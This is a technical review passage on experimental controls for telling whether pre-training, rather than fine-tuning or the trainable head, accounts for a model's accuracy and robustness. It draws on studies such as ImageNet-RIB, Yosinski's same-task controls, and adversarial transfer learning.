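Beating the random copy doesn't show that the features are good either. Jeon and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on signal strength in five frequency bands, and none of their six frozen pre-trained models beat it at recognising emotions or imagined movements.

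### Early layers that almost any pre-training supplies

An image network can learn the simple features of its early layers from very little data. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Self-Supervision*, pre-trained networks on a single photograph. They cropped, rescaled, rotated and recoloured it to make over a million training images, the same number as in ImageNet. They trained a linear probe on each of a network's five convolutional layers to recognise the ImageNet categories. The table shows the results for DeepCluster, which groups images by their features and trains the network to predict each image's group.

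| Source of the features | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 3 (%) | Layer 4 (%) | Layer 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| DeepCluster, one photograph | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| DeepCluster, 1.28 million photographs | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| Training with labels | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

Pre-training on a million photographs instead of one raises the score by one point at layer 2 and by almost ten points at layer 5. A study that tested only the first two layers could easily credit the large dataset with features that a single photograph would also have produced.

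Asano and colleagues also froze the first two layers and retrained the rest on ImageNet with labels. Accuracy was 42.6% with random frozen layers and between 49.5% and 52.5% with layers trained on one photograph, depending on the method. Hand-designed filters reached 49.2%, and full supervision reached 59.4%. The best one-photograph result closes about 60% of the gap between random frozen layers and full supervision, though Asano and colleagues describe their best results as close to full supervision. Some of the remaining 7 points may come from training all the layers together, as ordinary supervised training does, rather than from better early features.

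Later studies also found that useful early layers are easy to obtain. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) set each layer's weights to the directions in which its inputs vary most across natural images, without labels or any error signal. When they then trained the network with labels, it performed as well with its early layers frozen as with them trained. The first layer may not need to be learned at all, since in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022), deeper networks did almost equally well on CIFAR-10 whether it was frozen or learned.

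To credit a particular pre-training method or dataset, a study needs a baseline that uses little or no pre-training data, such as a backbone pre-trained on very few images or a set of hand-designed filters, frozen up to the same layer. It also needs tests with more layers frozen, where the differences between methods are visible.

### Losses that come from the cut itself

Layers trained together adapt to each other. If a researcher freezes the lower layers and resets the upper ones to random weights, the new upper layers may never learn to use the frozen features well. The score then falls even if the features are good.

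Yosinski and colleagues designed a control for this in the experiment described in the previous section. Call the half of the ImageNet categories that their first network learned task A, and the other half task B. For each number n of frozen layers, from 1 to 7, they compared:

- **The base network**, trained on task B in the ordinary way. It reached 62.5% accuracy.
- **The transfer network**, with n frozen layers from the task A network and new layers above them trained on task B.
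- **The same-task control**, with its first n layers copied from the base network and frozen. The layers above start from random weights and learn task B again.

The frozen layers of the same-task control come from a network that already performs task B well, so they can't be unsuited to the task. This splits the total loss into two parts:

loss from the cut = base accuracy − same-task control accuracy

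loss from unsuitable features = same-task control accuracy − transfer accuracy

With one or two frozen layers, the same-task control did as well as the base network. With three to six it did worse, especially with four or five, and with seven it did almost as well again because little remained to relearn. With three to five frozen layers, most of the transfer network's drop in performance therefore came from splitting the network between frozen and retrained layers. With six or seven, most of it came from features that were too specific to task A. Without the control, the whole drop with four or five frozen layers would have seemed to come from specialised features.

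The loss disappeared when the copied layers could also learn. This version of the control also gives a fairer estimate of the benefit of pre-training. The 2.1-point gain over the base network in the previous section came from networks trained for twice as long. Compared with a same-task control trained for the same time, the gain was 1.7 points.

Unsuitable features reduce accuracy more when the tasks are less similar. When Yosinski and colleagues put man-made objects in one task and natural ones in the other, accuracy with seven frozen layers fell by 25%, compared with 8% when they split the objects at random.

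These losses probably appear at different layers in other networks. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning harms object detectors on categories outside the new task. In two architectures, the harm grew with the number of trainable layers, but in a third it peaked at an intermediate number. The cut should also matter less when the upper layers start from their pre-trained weights, as in the masked autoencoder comparison, because those weights are already adapted to the frozen layers.

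Stitching experiments have the same problem in a stronger form. They connect the early layers of one frozen network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) joined two 24-layer image models after layer 2 and trained the connecting layer to classify satellite images. Accuracy was only 25.1%, although linear probes on the two original models reached 46.7% and 53.5%. First training the connecting layer to reproduce the second model's final features raised accuracy to 51.7%. The frozen weights were identical in both runs, so the low score came from a training failure, not missing information.

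Mai and colleagues also insert the same connecting layer into a single model to measure what the layer adds without a second network. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026), a study of networks that classify sprays of particles, includes such controls for both networks, at each of five depths and for every random seed.

### A trainable part that learns the task itself

A large trainable part can learn so much from the labels that the frozen part hardly matters. In an extreme case from *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023), image networks whose spatial filters stayed frozen at random values lost only 1.6–1.9% accuracy if they had trainable layers that mix the filters' outputs, but at least 16% if they didn't. Such layers can combine enough random filters into almost any filter.

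Researchers can test for this by repeating the comparison with trainable parts of several sizes. *Stylized Structural Patterns for Improved Neural Network Pre-training* (2025) compares a backbone pre-trained on real photographs (ImageNet-100) with one pre-trained on synthetic fractal images. On ImageNet-100, the photograph backbone leads by 30 points with a linear head (78.2% to 48.5%) and by 14 with a larger, non-linear head (70.7% to 56.3%). Only about half of that narrowing comes from the synthetic backbone improving, by 7.8 points. The rest comes from the photograph backbone losing 7.5 points. On flower photographs, the lead is about 15 points with either head.

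These runs also need a control with a frozen random backbone. If its score catches up with that of the pre-trained backbone as the trainable part grows, the trainable part is learning the task by itself. In the study by Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, replacing linear classifiers with non-linear ones reduced the lead of pre-trained over random weights from 2.6 points to 0.9 for the time series model MOMENT-Large. For Mantis, another time series model, it increased the lead from 1.2 points to 4.0, which suggests that pre-training had supplied information that a linear classifier could not use.

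The number of labels matters for the same reason. In *On the benefits of self-taught learning for brain decoding*, Germani, Fromont and Maumet (2022) pre-trained a network to compress and reconstruct maps of brain activity, then trained it to recognise which of 23 experimental conditions a map came from. Pre-training added 3.4 points with labelled maps from 50 people and 1.5 points with maps from 393.

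Having fewer labels does not always make the gain from pre-training much larger. PhaseSwap's lead over training from scratch, measured on new patients, was 3.6 points when 20% of the patients were available for training and 3.3 points when 75% were. Jeon and colleagues cut the labels to 10% and compared frozen pre-trained and random networks in 18 cases. The pre-trained network's lead grew by more than 0.02 in only five cases, and in three of those it still did not outperform the random network.

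### Last layers that serve the pre-training task

The last layers of a backbone can specialise in the pre-training task, which lowers the score of a fully frozen network. This happens, for example, in a masked autoencoder with a small decoder. Germani and colleagues tested for such specialisation by freezing different numbers of their network's five convolutional layers, using labelled maps from 50 people.

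| Frozen layers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (full fine-tuning) | 87.0 |
| 1–2 | 86.7 |
| 1–3 | 86.8 |
| 1–4 | 86.1 |
| 1–5 | 80.4 |

Training from scratch gave 83.6%. Freezing all five pre-trained layers gave a lower score, which makes pre-training look harmful. But the same pre-trained weights beat training from scratch by 2.5 points when the fifth layer was trainable.

The jump from 80.4% to 86.1% has two possible explanations. The fifth layer may have specialised in reconstructing maps, or an extra trainable layer may have learned more from the labels. Another of their experiments supports the first explanation. They copied only the first four pre-trained layers, gave the fifth random weights and trained the whole network. It reached 86.6%, so the pre-trained fifth layer added at most 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Freezing four and then five layers with random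 weights would show how much an extra trainable layer contributes by itself.

The from-scratch figure is also a slightly mismatched control, because the network trained from scratch had four layers and the pre-trained one had five. Germani and colleagues had chosen the best settings for each separately.

*Beyond Accuracy* reports an even larger contrast for NeuroRVQ, a brain-recording model. Its average balanced accuracy over five tasks was 51% with a frozen backbone, 61% when trained from scratch and 80% after full fine-tuning. Starting from the pre-trained weights therefore added 19 points over training from scratch, although the frozen score alone would suggest that pre-training had failed. Finding out which layers were responsible would require unfreezing the network in steps.

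Probing the earlier layers is a test that needs less compute, but a better result from an earlier layer doesn't prove that pre-training specialised the later ones. Asano and colleagues found that accuracy also falls slightly towards the last layer when the weights are random. In one of Jeon and colleagues' own models, an early layer beat the output by 0.20 AUROC. A copy with random weights showed the same pattern, so the architecture was the cause.

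Researchers also have to choose the layer using validation data, because choosing it by test score can create a false result. Jeon and colleagues found that picking the best layer this way inflated its test score by 0.034 on average. In 9 of 36 cases, an earlier layer seemed to beat the output only because of this inflation.

### Comparisons for a sound claim

No study described here includes all of these comparisons, but a narrow claim may need only some of them. For example, a claim that one method's early layers are better than another's depends mostly on the comparison in the second row.

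| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained and random weights, frozen in the same layers, with several random draws | The architecture and the trainable part produce the score without pre-training |
| The method under test and a cheap rival (one image, very little data or hand-designed filters), frozen at the same depth | Almost any pre-training would supply these features |
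| A network trained on the target task and the same network with its lower layers frozen and its upper layers retrained on that task | The loss comes from separating layers that had adapted to each other |
| Several sizes of trainable part and several amounts of labels, each with a frozen random backbone | The trainable part learns the task from the labels |
| The fully frozen backbone and the same backbone with its last layers trainable, or a probe on an earlier layer chosen on validation data | The score is low because pre-training produced poor features throughout |
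| The partly frozen network and the same architecture trained from scratch with settings that suit it | The frozen features beat random ones but are no better than ordinary training on the task |
| The frozen backbone and a simple classifier on hand-designed features | The task is so easy that it needs no pre-trained network |

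## Finding out whether robustness came from pre-training and survives

A network can learn to cope with unusual inputs in pre-training and lose that ability in fine-tuning, even while its accuracy on the task goes up. A finished model can also be robust for reasons unrelated to pre-training, such as varied fine-tuning data. Testing the finished model alone can't separate these cases. The investigator needs robustness scores, on the same test, for four versions of one architecture:

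1. The pre-trained model before any training on the task. This version needs a head that already works, so it exists only for models like CLIP, which can build a head from category names, or for tasks that use the same categories as pre-training.
2. The frozen pre-trained backbone with a linear head trained on the task.
3. The pre-trained network after full fine-tuning on the same data.
4. The same architecture trained on the task from scratch.

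| Difference in robustness | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned minus from scratch | What pre-training still contributes to the finished model |
| Pre-trained minus fully fine-tuned | The total loss during fine-tuning |
| Pre-trained minus frozen backbone | The part of the loss that comes from the new head |
| Frozen backbone minus fully fine-tuned | The part of the loss that comes with training the backbone |

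The last two differences add up to the total loss. Any of the four differences can be negative. For example, if the fully fine-tuned model is less robust than the one trained from scratch, pre-training has introduced a weakness. When the versions differ in in-distribution (ID) accuracy, the comparison should use effective robustness or checkpoints with equal ID accuracy.

Most studies cover only some of these versions. The ten-shift experiment of Kumar and colleagues, for instance, compared the frozen and fully fine-tuned ones.

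### Large pre-training datasets and ImageNet-RIB

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, introduced a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB. It uses eight datasets that show ImageNet categories in altered or unusual forms, including sketches, cartoons, digitally corrupted photographs and objects seen from odd angles. The researchers fine-tune a model on one dataset, i, and test it on the other seven before and after. The score for that round is

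RIᵢ = average over the other seven datasets of (accuracy after − accuracy before)

They repeat this with each dataset in turn and average the eight scores.

The main comparison used models already trained on the standard ImageNet photographs, so that they all shared one set of output categories. "Before" therefore means after this ImageNet training but before the last round of fine-tuning. The table gives average out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy for the mid-sized vision transformer ViT-B/16. The figures after that fine-tuning are the starting accuracy plus the benchmark score.

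| Original pre-training data | Before (%) | After linear probing (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million labelled images | 42.7 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million labelled images | 57.8 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| OpenAI's set, 400 million captioned images | 60.6 | 58.6 | 22.6 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion captioned images | 61.5 | 59.5 | 23.4 |

The two models with the most pre-training data start as the most robust and end as the least robust after full fine-tuning. For the LAION-2B model, the new head lowers robustness by 2 points, and training the backbone lowers it by another 36. LP-FT, which trains the head first, only reduces the total drop from 38.1 points to 37.1. This is partly to be expected, because these models already had a head that fitted their features.

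The size of the collapse depends heavily on the training settings. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 for every model. With AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points. Hwang and colleagues report that the two large-data models were still the least robust of the ViT-B/16 models. They presumably mean that these models lost the most, since a 4.8-point loss would leave the LAION-2B model at about 57%, well above the 44% that the ImageNet model reached with the original settings. The experiment therefore shows that large-scale pre-training can leave a model easy to damage, but not that such a model has to end up worse.

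The researchers also tested whether the captions, rather than the amount of data, could explain the collapse. They fine-tuned smaller CLIP models (ViT-B/32) straight from contrastive pre-training, with heads built from category names. Average OOD accuracy fell from 39% to 31% for a model pre-trained on 100 million LAION images, from 43% to 19% with 400 million, and from 49% to 16% with 2 billion. All three models learned from captions, but the drop grew with the amount of data, so captions alone can't explain the collapse. The supervised models in the study did not collapse, but they were all pre-trained on far less data.

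The unusual style of the fine-tuning images was not the cause either, because the LAION-2B model still lost 32 points on sketches when the researchers fine-tuned it on the ordinary photographs of the ImageNet validation set. The small amount of fine-tuning data seems to matter more. Training a LAION-2B model on a few images per ImageNet category damaged it much more than training on many, and also lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

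In the worst case, fine-tuning on 196 kinds of car cut the smaller LAION-2B model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 66.6% to 6.8%. Someone who tested only OOD images could mistake this for a loss of robustness, when the model had lost most of its general ability to recognise objects.

Feature drift was also largest in the two large-data models. It was especially strong at one layer in the sixth block, but freezing that layer increased the loss from 38.1 to 50.1 points. How much a layer drifted was again a poor guide to where the damage came from.

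A frozen backbone did not always protect robustness. ResNet-50, a convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet, lost 11.2 points under linear probing and 5.2 under full fine-tuning. The retrained head may rely on features that work only for the fine-tuning dataset. The cause could also be the network's batch normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the activations. These averages can change during training even when the weights are frozen, so an investigator should freeze the averages too.

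ImageNet-RIB measures how much robustness a model loses during fine-tuning, but it does not include a model trained from scratch for comparison. A model that has lost 38 points may still be far more robust than one without pre-training, particularly when the fine-tuning dataset is small.

### Pre-training data and wildlife cameras

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, compare fine-tuned pre-trained models with models trained from scratch, and find that robustness from pre-training survives full fine-tuning. Their task, iWildCam, is to recognise 182 animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, with about 130,000 training images. The ID test images come from the same cameras on other days, and the OOD images come from different cameras. Scores are F1 averaged over species, so rare species count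 as much as common ones.

Miller and colleagues had found two separate trend lines on this task. At the same ID score, networks pre-trained on ImageNet had clearly higher OOD scores than networks trained from scratch. Ramanujan and colleagues chose the task for this reason. They changed one property of the pre-training data at a time, fine-tuned several convolutional architectures, and checked whether the line moved.

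- **Amount of data.** This mattered most. Pre-training on 25,000 images, about a fifth of the size of the fine-tuning set, already gave a noticeable benefit. With 5,000 images, the networks were about as robust as those trained from scratch.
- **Detail of the labels.** Merging the 1,000 ImageNet categories into 232 broader ones reduced robustness slightly, and merging them into 17 reduced it further. Even with five categories, pre-training still helped.
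- **Subject.** Networks pre-trained only on objects were as robust as those pre-trained only on animals, although the task consists entirely of animals. The animal networks had slightly higher scores overall.
- **Variety.** For a fixed number of images, it made no difference whether they came from many categories or few.
- **Source.** ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, worked equally well. Synthetic fractal images helped much less. With 150,000 images, pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion matched real photographs, but with a million they fell slightly behind.

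The result for objects and animals shows why it is risky to explain robustness by what the pre-training images depict. If a company pre-trained on animals and got a robust wildlife classifier, pre-training on photographs of furniture and tools might have made the classifier just as robust.

This seems to conflict with ImageNet-RIB, where more pre-training data went with a larger loss of robustness, but the two studies cover different amounts of pre-training data. Most of the iWildCam comparisons use at most 1.3 million pre-training images, while the collapse in ImageNet-RIB appears between 100 million and 400 million. The iWildCam task also has plenty of fine-tuning data. Ramanujan and colleagues also tested CLIP models on iWildCam, including some pre-trained on 400 million images. These fell on the same line as models pre-trained on ImageNet, so the extra data brought neither additional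 effective robustness nor a collapse.

They also found that most architectures stayed close to the trend line for pre-trained models across 12 passes through the data, with no consistent movement up or down. Andreassen and colleagues, by contrast, had observed a steady decline in robustness during fine-tuning in other models. Researchers therefore have to check for each task whether robustness fades during fine-tuning.

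The benefit also depends on the distribution shift. Ramanujan and colleagues note that pre-training does not produce a separate line on fMoW, a satellite-image task, and produces one for only some pairs of image styles in DomainNet. They leave open what distinguishes the shifts where pre-training helps.

### Failures that pre-training can and cannot fix

Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose that pre-training helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data but does not correct biases in that data.

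Their theory uses logistic regression, a linear classifier with one layer of weights w. For one training example with input x and label y (either 1 or −1), the loss is

log(1 + exp(−y · wᵀx))

As with the backbone in the linear model of Kumar and colleagues, training never changes w in a direction perpendicular to all the training inputs. If the loss has a minimum and the learning rate is suitable, training ends at

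final weights = w⋆ + (the part of the starting weights perpendicular to all training inputs)

where w⋆ depends only on the fine-tuning data. If the second input number is zero in every training example, as in the earlier worked example, the second weight keeps its starting value, while the first ends at the same value whatever it was at the start. A good pre-trained value for the second weight helps on test inputs where that number is not zero. On inputs like the training data, pre-training makes no difference.

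This theory includes no separate head whose changes during fine-tuning could damage what the network gained from pre-training, so it gives an upper bound on how much fine-tuning could preserve.

To test the idea in real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues built four artificial shifts from ImageNet. Two introduce nothing unseen in training. One removes a link between colour tint and category that was present in the training images, and the other changes only the frequencies of the categories. The remaining two introduce something unseen, either random tints or upside-down images. Fine-tuned CLIP and supervised models had almost no effective robustness on the first two shifts and a good deal on the last two, whether they were trained with full fine-tuning, LP-FT or fine-tuning from a head built from category names.

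Natural shifts usually mix both kinds, so the researchers trained a classifier to separate shifted images that could pass for ImageNet photographs from those that could not. Among sketches and artistic renditions, 55 pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on the images that could not pass. On ImageNetV2, which was meant to reproduce the original dataset, effective robustness was low for both groups of images. No model exceeded 1.8 points there, including one with a billion weights and two billion pre-training images.

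Hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, gives a practical example. In the collection, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier can use gender as a clue and fail on blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset gave little effective robustness. The researchers then made a set of only 64 images, all of women, in which each photograph appears once with its real hair colour and once with an edited one. Fine-tuning on this set gave high accuracy and high effective robustness. Training from scratch on such pairs also gave robust models, but they needed many more examples to reach similar accuracy. In this case the fine-tuning data protected against bias, and pre-training let the model learn from so few images and generalize to men.

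On fMoW too, CLIP pre-training and correcting the bias fixed largely different errors. The researchers corrected the bias by retraining the head on data balanced across world regions. They found some benefit from pre-training on this task, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues report no separate trend line. One likely reason for the difference is that the researchers scored the worst-performing region instead of the average.

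If pre-trained and from-scratch models are equally robust on a shift, the investigator should check whether the shifted images contain anything new before concluding that fine-tuning destroyed a benefit of pre-training. If the shift only exposes bias in the task data, pre-training may never have improved robustness to it. This rule is not exact, and the theory behind it covers only linear models.

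### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another form of robustness is detecting inputs that belong to none of a classifier's categories. A common method flags an input when the classifier's highest predicted probability is low. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested this method on images that resembled the backbone's pre-training data but fell outside the task's categories. The task was CIFAR-10 classification, and the images came from ImageNet categories that CIFAR-10 does not include.

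The table gives AUROC, the percentage of pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one unfamiliar image in which the classifier is more confident about the CIFAR-10 image. Random guessing would score 50. SwAV and MoCo v2, like BYOL and DINO, learn by matching views of an image.

| Architecture and pre-training | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 95.8 | 97.1 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 86.0 | 95.7 |
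| ResNet-50, SwAV | 81.1 | 94.2 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 69.4 | 93.0 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 98.2 | 99.4 |
| ViT-S, DINO | 80.0 | 99.1 |

With a frozen ResNet-50 backbone, supervised pre-training leads MoCo v2 by 26 points, although the two classifiers are almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10. Full fine-tuning cuts the lead to 4 points. A ceiling effect explains only part of the narrowing, because MoCo v2 also ranks fewer pairs wrongly relative to the supervised model, falling from about seven times as many with a frozen backbone to about two and a half times as many after full fine-tuning.

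Miyai and colleagues attribute the narrowing to forgetting, in which full fine-tuning erases what the backbone had learned about the unfamiliar images, but they don't test this. The results are equally consistent with fine-tuning gathering the CIFAR-10 images into tighter groups and leaving other images outside. Training a probe for the ImageNet categories on each backbone before and after fine-tuning would help decide between these explanations. If forgetting is the cause, the probe's accuracy should be much lower after fine-tuning.

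The frozen models scored low because the scores relied on the head's confidence, not because the features lacked the necessary information. When the researchers ignored the head and measured the distance from each image's features to those of the nearest CIFAR-10 training images, the frozen MoCo v2 backbone separated the two sets almost perfectly. Full fine-tuning improved the confidence-based scores for every model.

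### An advantage that mostly survived

In *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2022) compared supervised pre-training with methods that match views of an image, all of which they call contrastive. They found a difference in robustness that full fine-tuning reduced but mostly did not remove.

Their distortions are more drastic than ordinary image noise. Some make the whole dataset much darker or brighter. Others cut every image into patches and shuffle the patches, or shuffle the pixels within each patch. The researchers fix each distortion in advance and apply it in the same way to every image in the dataset. The test is therefore how well a pre-trained network adapts to a distorted world, which is different from meeting distorted images for the first time after training. They measure the loss as

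relative drop = (accuracy on original data − accuracy on distorted data) / accuracy on original data

The table shows the drop for ResNet-50, averaged over six distortions and five datasets. For the frozen backbones, a nearest-neighbour classifier replaces the trained head.

| Pre-training | Drop with frozen backbone (%) | Drop after full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 39.8 | 26.1 |
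| MoCo v2 | 35.7 | 21.5 |
| SimSiam | 34.4 | 21.6 |
| SwAV | 34.5 | 22.8 |
| SimCLR v2 | 36.5 | 24.4 |
| BYOL | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Barlow Twins | 34.7 | 28.7 |

With a frozen backbone, every contrastive method here beats supervised pre-training, and all but Barlow Twins still do after full fine-tuning. The contrastive methods' average advantage falls from 4.6 points to 2.1. MoCo v2 keeps all its lead, while BYOL keeps only about a quarter.

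The optimiser may account for some of these differences. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the supervised, MoCo v2, SimSiam and SimCLR v2 models with stochastic gradient descent, and the others with AdamW, to get comparable accuracy on undistorted images. The fairest comparisons are within the first group, where all three contrastive methods keep an advantage of 1.8 to 4.6 points over the supervised model. The reversal for Barlow Twins is harder to interpret because the optimiser also changed.

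They suggest that contrastive methods preserve more of the variation within each category, which supervised training compresses. To test this, they added a term to supervised pre-training that spreads the features more evenly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with 4-by-4 patch shuffling rose from 39.7% to 44.3%, with no loss of accuracy on the original images. This supports the explanation for a frozen backbone on a small dataset, but it doesn't show why the advantage survives full fine-tuning.

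### Robustness to adversarial attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to see, that someone has calculated to cause an error. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from an image, repeatedly changes its pixels in the direction that increases the model's loss, and keeps every pixel within a distance ε of its original value. Adversarial training uses such images as training examples:

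minimise over the trainable weights: the average of [the highest loss the attack can find within ε]

In a fine-tuned model, this kind of robustness can come from an adversarially trained backbone or from adversarial training on the task.

Backbones without such training can pass on a weakness instead. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) compares three versions of ResNet-18 on seven image tasks, all learned by ordinary training. The paper uses "partial fine-tuning" to mean training only the head, which this report calls linear probing. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under a weak PGD attack.

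| Task | From scratch (%) | Frozen backbone (%) | Fully fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6 / 40.2 | 86.5 / 3.4 | 89.8 / 15.7 |
| Flowers | 61.3 / 56.0 | 88.0 / 8.2 | 92.0 / 27.9 |
| Cars | 74.5 / 53.6 | 41.9 / 0.1 | 81.3 / 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 / 57.3 | 78.5 / 0.0 | 95.5 / 1.3 |

In all seven tasks, the model trained from scratch was the most accurate under attack and the frozen model was the least accurate. CIFAR-10 is the clearest case because the from-scratch and fully fine-tuned models have the same clean accuracy. According to the first row of the procedure's table, pre-training contributed −56 points of robustness on CIFAR-10.

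A stronger attack shrinks most of these gaps. Under AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods, and with the same limit on perturbation size, the from-scratch model's accuracy falls to 5.6% on pets and 3.5% on flowers. The fully fine-tuned model scores 1.0% and 11.4%, so it is now ahead on flowers. Much of the from-scratch models' apparent robustness was probably due to the weaker attack missing errors. On CIFAR-10, the from-scratch model still has a large lead, at 18.6% against 0.4%.

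Universal perturbations, fixed patterns that cause errors when added to almost any image, provide better evidence that the weakness is inherited. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues calculated such patterns for the ImageNet model and added them to the images of the other tasks. The patterns badly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned models but hardly affected those trained from scratch. In an artificial letter-recognition task, a pattern calculated for the finished fine-tuned model already caused errors in the first batches of fine-tuning, before the model had learned much from the letters. Both results indicate that the fine-tuned networks still relied on fragile features from ImageNet.

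#### Separating inherited from acquired robustness

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, start from a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet. They fine-tune it twice on the same task, once in the ordinary way and once adversarially. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't teach resistance to attacks, so any robustness the model has afterwards must come from the backbone. The additional robustness after adversarial fine-tuning counts as acquired during fine-tuning.

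The table applies this to the Swin-B transformer and Caltech256, a set of object photographs. The last column is the accuracy under attack multiplied by the share that was not acquired.

| What fine-tuning changes | Accuracy under attack after adversarial fine-tuning (%) | Share acquired in fine-tuning (%) | Inherited part (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only (linear probing) | 54.5 | 13 | about 47 |
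| Head and added prompt vectors | 53.1 | 78 | about 12 |
| All weights | 49.1 | 99 | about 0.5 |

The three final scores are similar, but they have different origins. Linear probing gets nearly all its robustness from the backbone. Ordinary full fine-tuning destroys almost all the inherited robustness, so adversarial training has to provide it.

The 99% overstates how much robustness the model gained from adversarial fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning may also have protected existing robustness that ordinary fine-tuning would have destroyed, and the subtraction counts this as a gain. A simple check is to run the same adversarial fine-tuning from a backbone without adversarial pre-training. In every setting Hua and colleagues tried, including full fine-tuning, this produced less robust models than starting from the robust backbone. So the robust backbone contributed something that the first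 subtraction left out.

Varying the strength of the attack provides a second check. The robust backbone was probably pre-trained only on perturbations up to ε = 4/255, while fine-tuning used up to 8/255. On photographs of dog breeds, linear probing reached 73.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255, ahead of every other method that started from a random head. At 8/255 it reached 30.9%, behind all of these methods except full fine-tuning. This is expected if its robustness came from pre-training, since linear probing would then have only the protection the backbone had already learned.

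A frozen robust backbone also works better when its features suit the task. On CIFAR-10, adversarial linear probing had 37.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 59.1% for adversarial full fine-tuning. Across 51 models and five datasets, the probe's robustness relative to full fine-tuning correlated at 0.90 with its relative accuracy when both methods used ordinary training. Researchers can therefore use an ordinary probe, which takes little compute, to predict whether freezing will preserve useful robustness.

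The starting head also affects the results of adversarial fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues first trained the head adversarially on the frozen backbone, then fine-tuned the whole network adversarially, much as LP-FT does with ordinary training. Compared with starting from a random head, this raised average accuracy over the five datasets from 40.0% to 46.3% under attack and from 76.3% to 84.0% on clean inputs.

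#### Why freezing preserves weaknesses as well as strengths

Full fine-tuning gave more robustness than linear probing in the 2021 study but often less in the 2023 one. The difference lies in what the backbone had to pass on. With a frozen backbone g and head v, a perturbation δ changes the output by

v · (g(x + δ) − g(x))

The bracket depends only on the backbone. Training the head can change how much each feature counts, but not how far a permitted perturbation can shift it. Suppose the only useful feature differs by 1 between two categories, and a perturbation can shift it by 2. Doubling the feature's weight doubles the effect of both, so no head can make the classifier safe. If the perturbation could shift the feature by only 0.1, almost any accurate head would be safe.

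Even adversarial training of the head could not make a model with an ordinary backbone robust, because the head cannot replace the backbone's fragile features. Hua and colleagues found that such a model stayed below 5% accuracy under attack on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech256. CLIP backbones did no better than ordinary ImageNet ones, so pre-training on more data did not substitute for adversarial pre-training. Full fine-tuning worked best with these backbones because it could replace the fragile features. It can also replace robust features when nothing in the fine-tuning data favors keeping them.

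A low robustness score with a frozen backbone can mean that pre-training produced fragile features, and a high score after full fine-tuning can mean that training on the task data repaired them. Crediting pre-training with robustness requires a comparison with a randomly initialized backbone, just as crediting it with accuracy does. Someone choosing a model to deploy needs to know the backbone's weaknesses before deciding to freeze it.

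## Judging whether fine-tuning has cancelled a pre-training gain

When a pre-trained model and one trained from scratch reach the same score on a task, fine-tuning may have destroyed what pre-training supplied, or the model trained from scratch may have learned the same things from the labels. Or pre-training may never have supplied anything the test could measure.

### Training from scratch until it catches up

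The classic case is *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018), which trained object detectors on 118,000 labelled COCO photographs, starting from either random weights or a backbone pre-trained on labelled ImageNet images. The table shows average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Training steps on COCO | From scratch | Pre-trained | Lead of pre-training |
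|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 | +3.5 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 | +1.3 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 | +0.3 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 | +0.2 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | −0.2 |

At 180,000 steps, a normal length for fine-tuning, the pre-trained ResNet-50 led the network trained from scratch by 3.5 points. With longer training, the pre-trained network gained 0.8 points and the other gained 4.5, which erased the lead. With the larger ResNet-101 backbone, a lead of 3.6 points became a deficit of 0.5. The experiment shows that COCO has enough labels to train a good detector without ImageNet features, but not that fine-tuning destroyed those features, since the pre-trained ResNet-50 improved with longer training.

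It is fair to train the network that started from random weights for longer, because the pre-trained network had already seen 1.28 million ImageNet photographs about 100 times each. Including fine-tuning, the pre-trained network processed around 130 million images, compared with 8.5 million for the network trained from scratch. COCO images are much larger than ImageNet images, so both networks processed about the same number of pixels.

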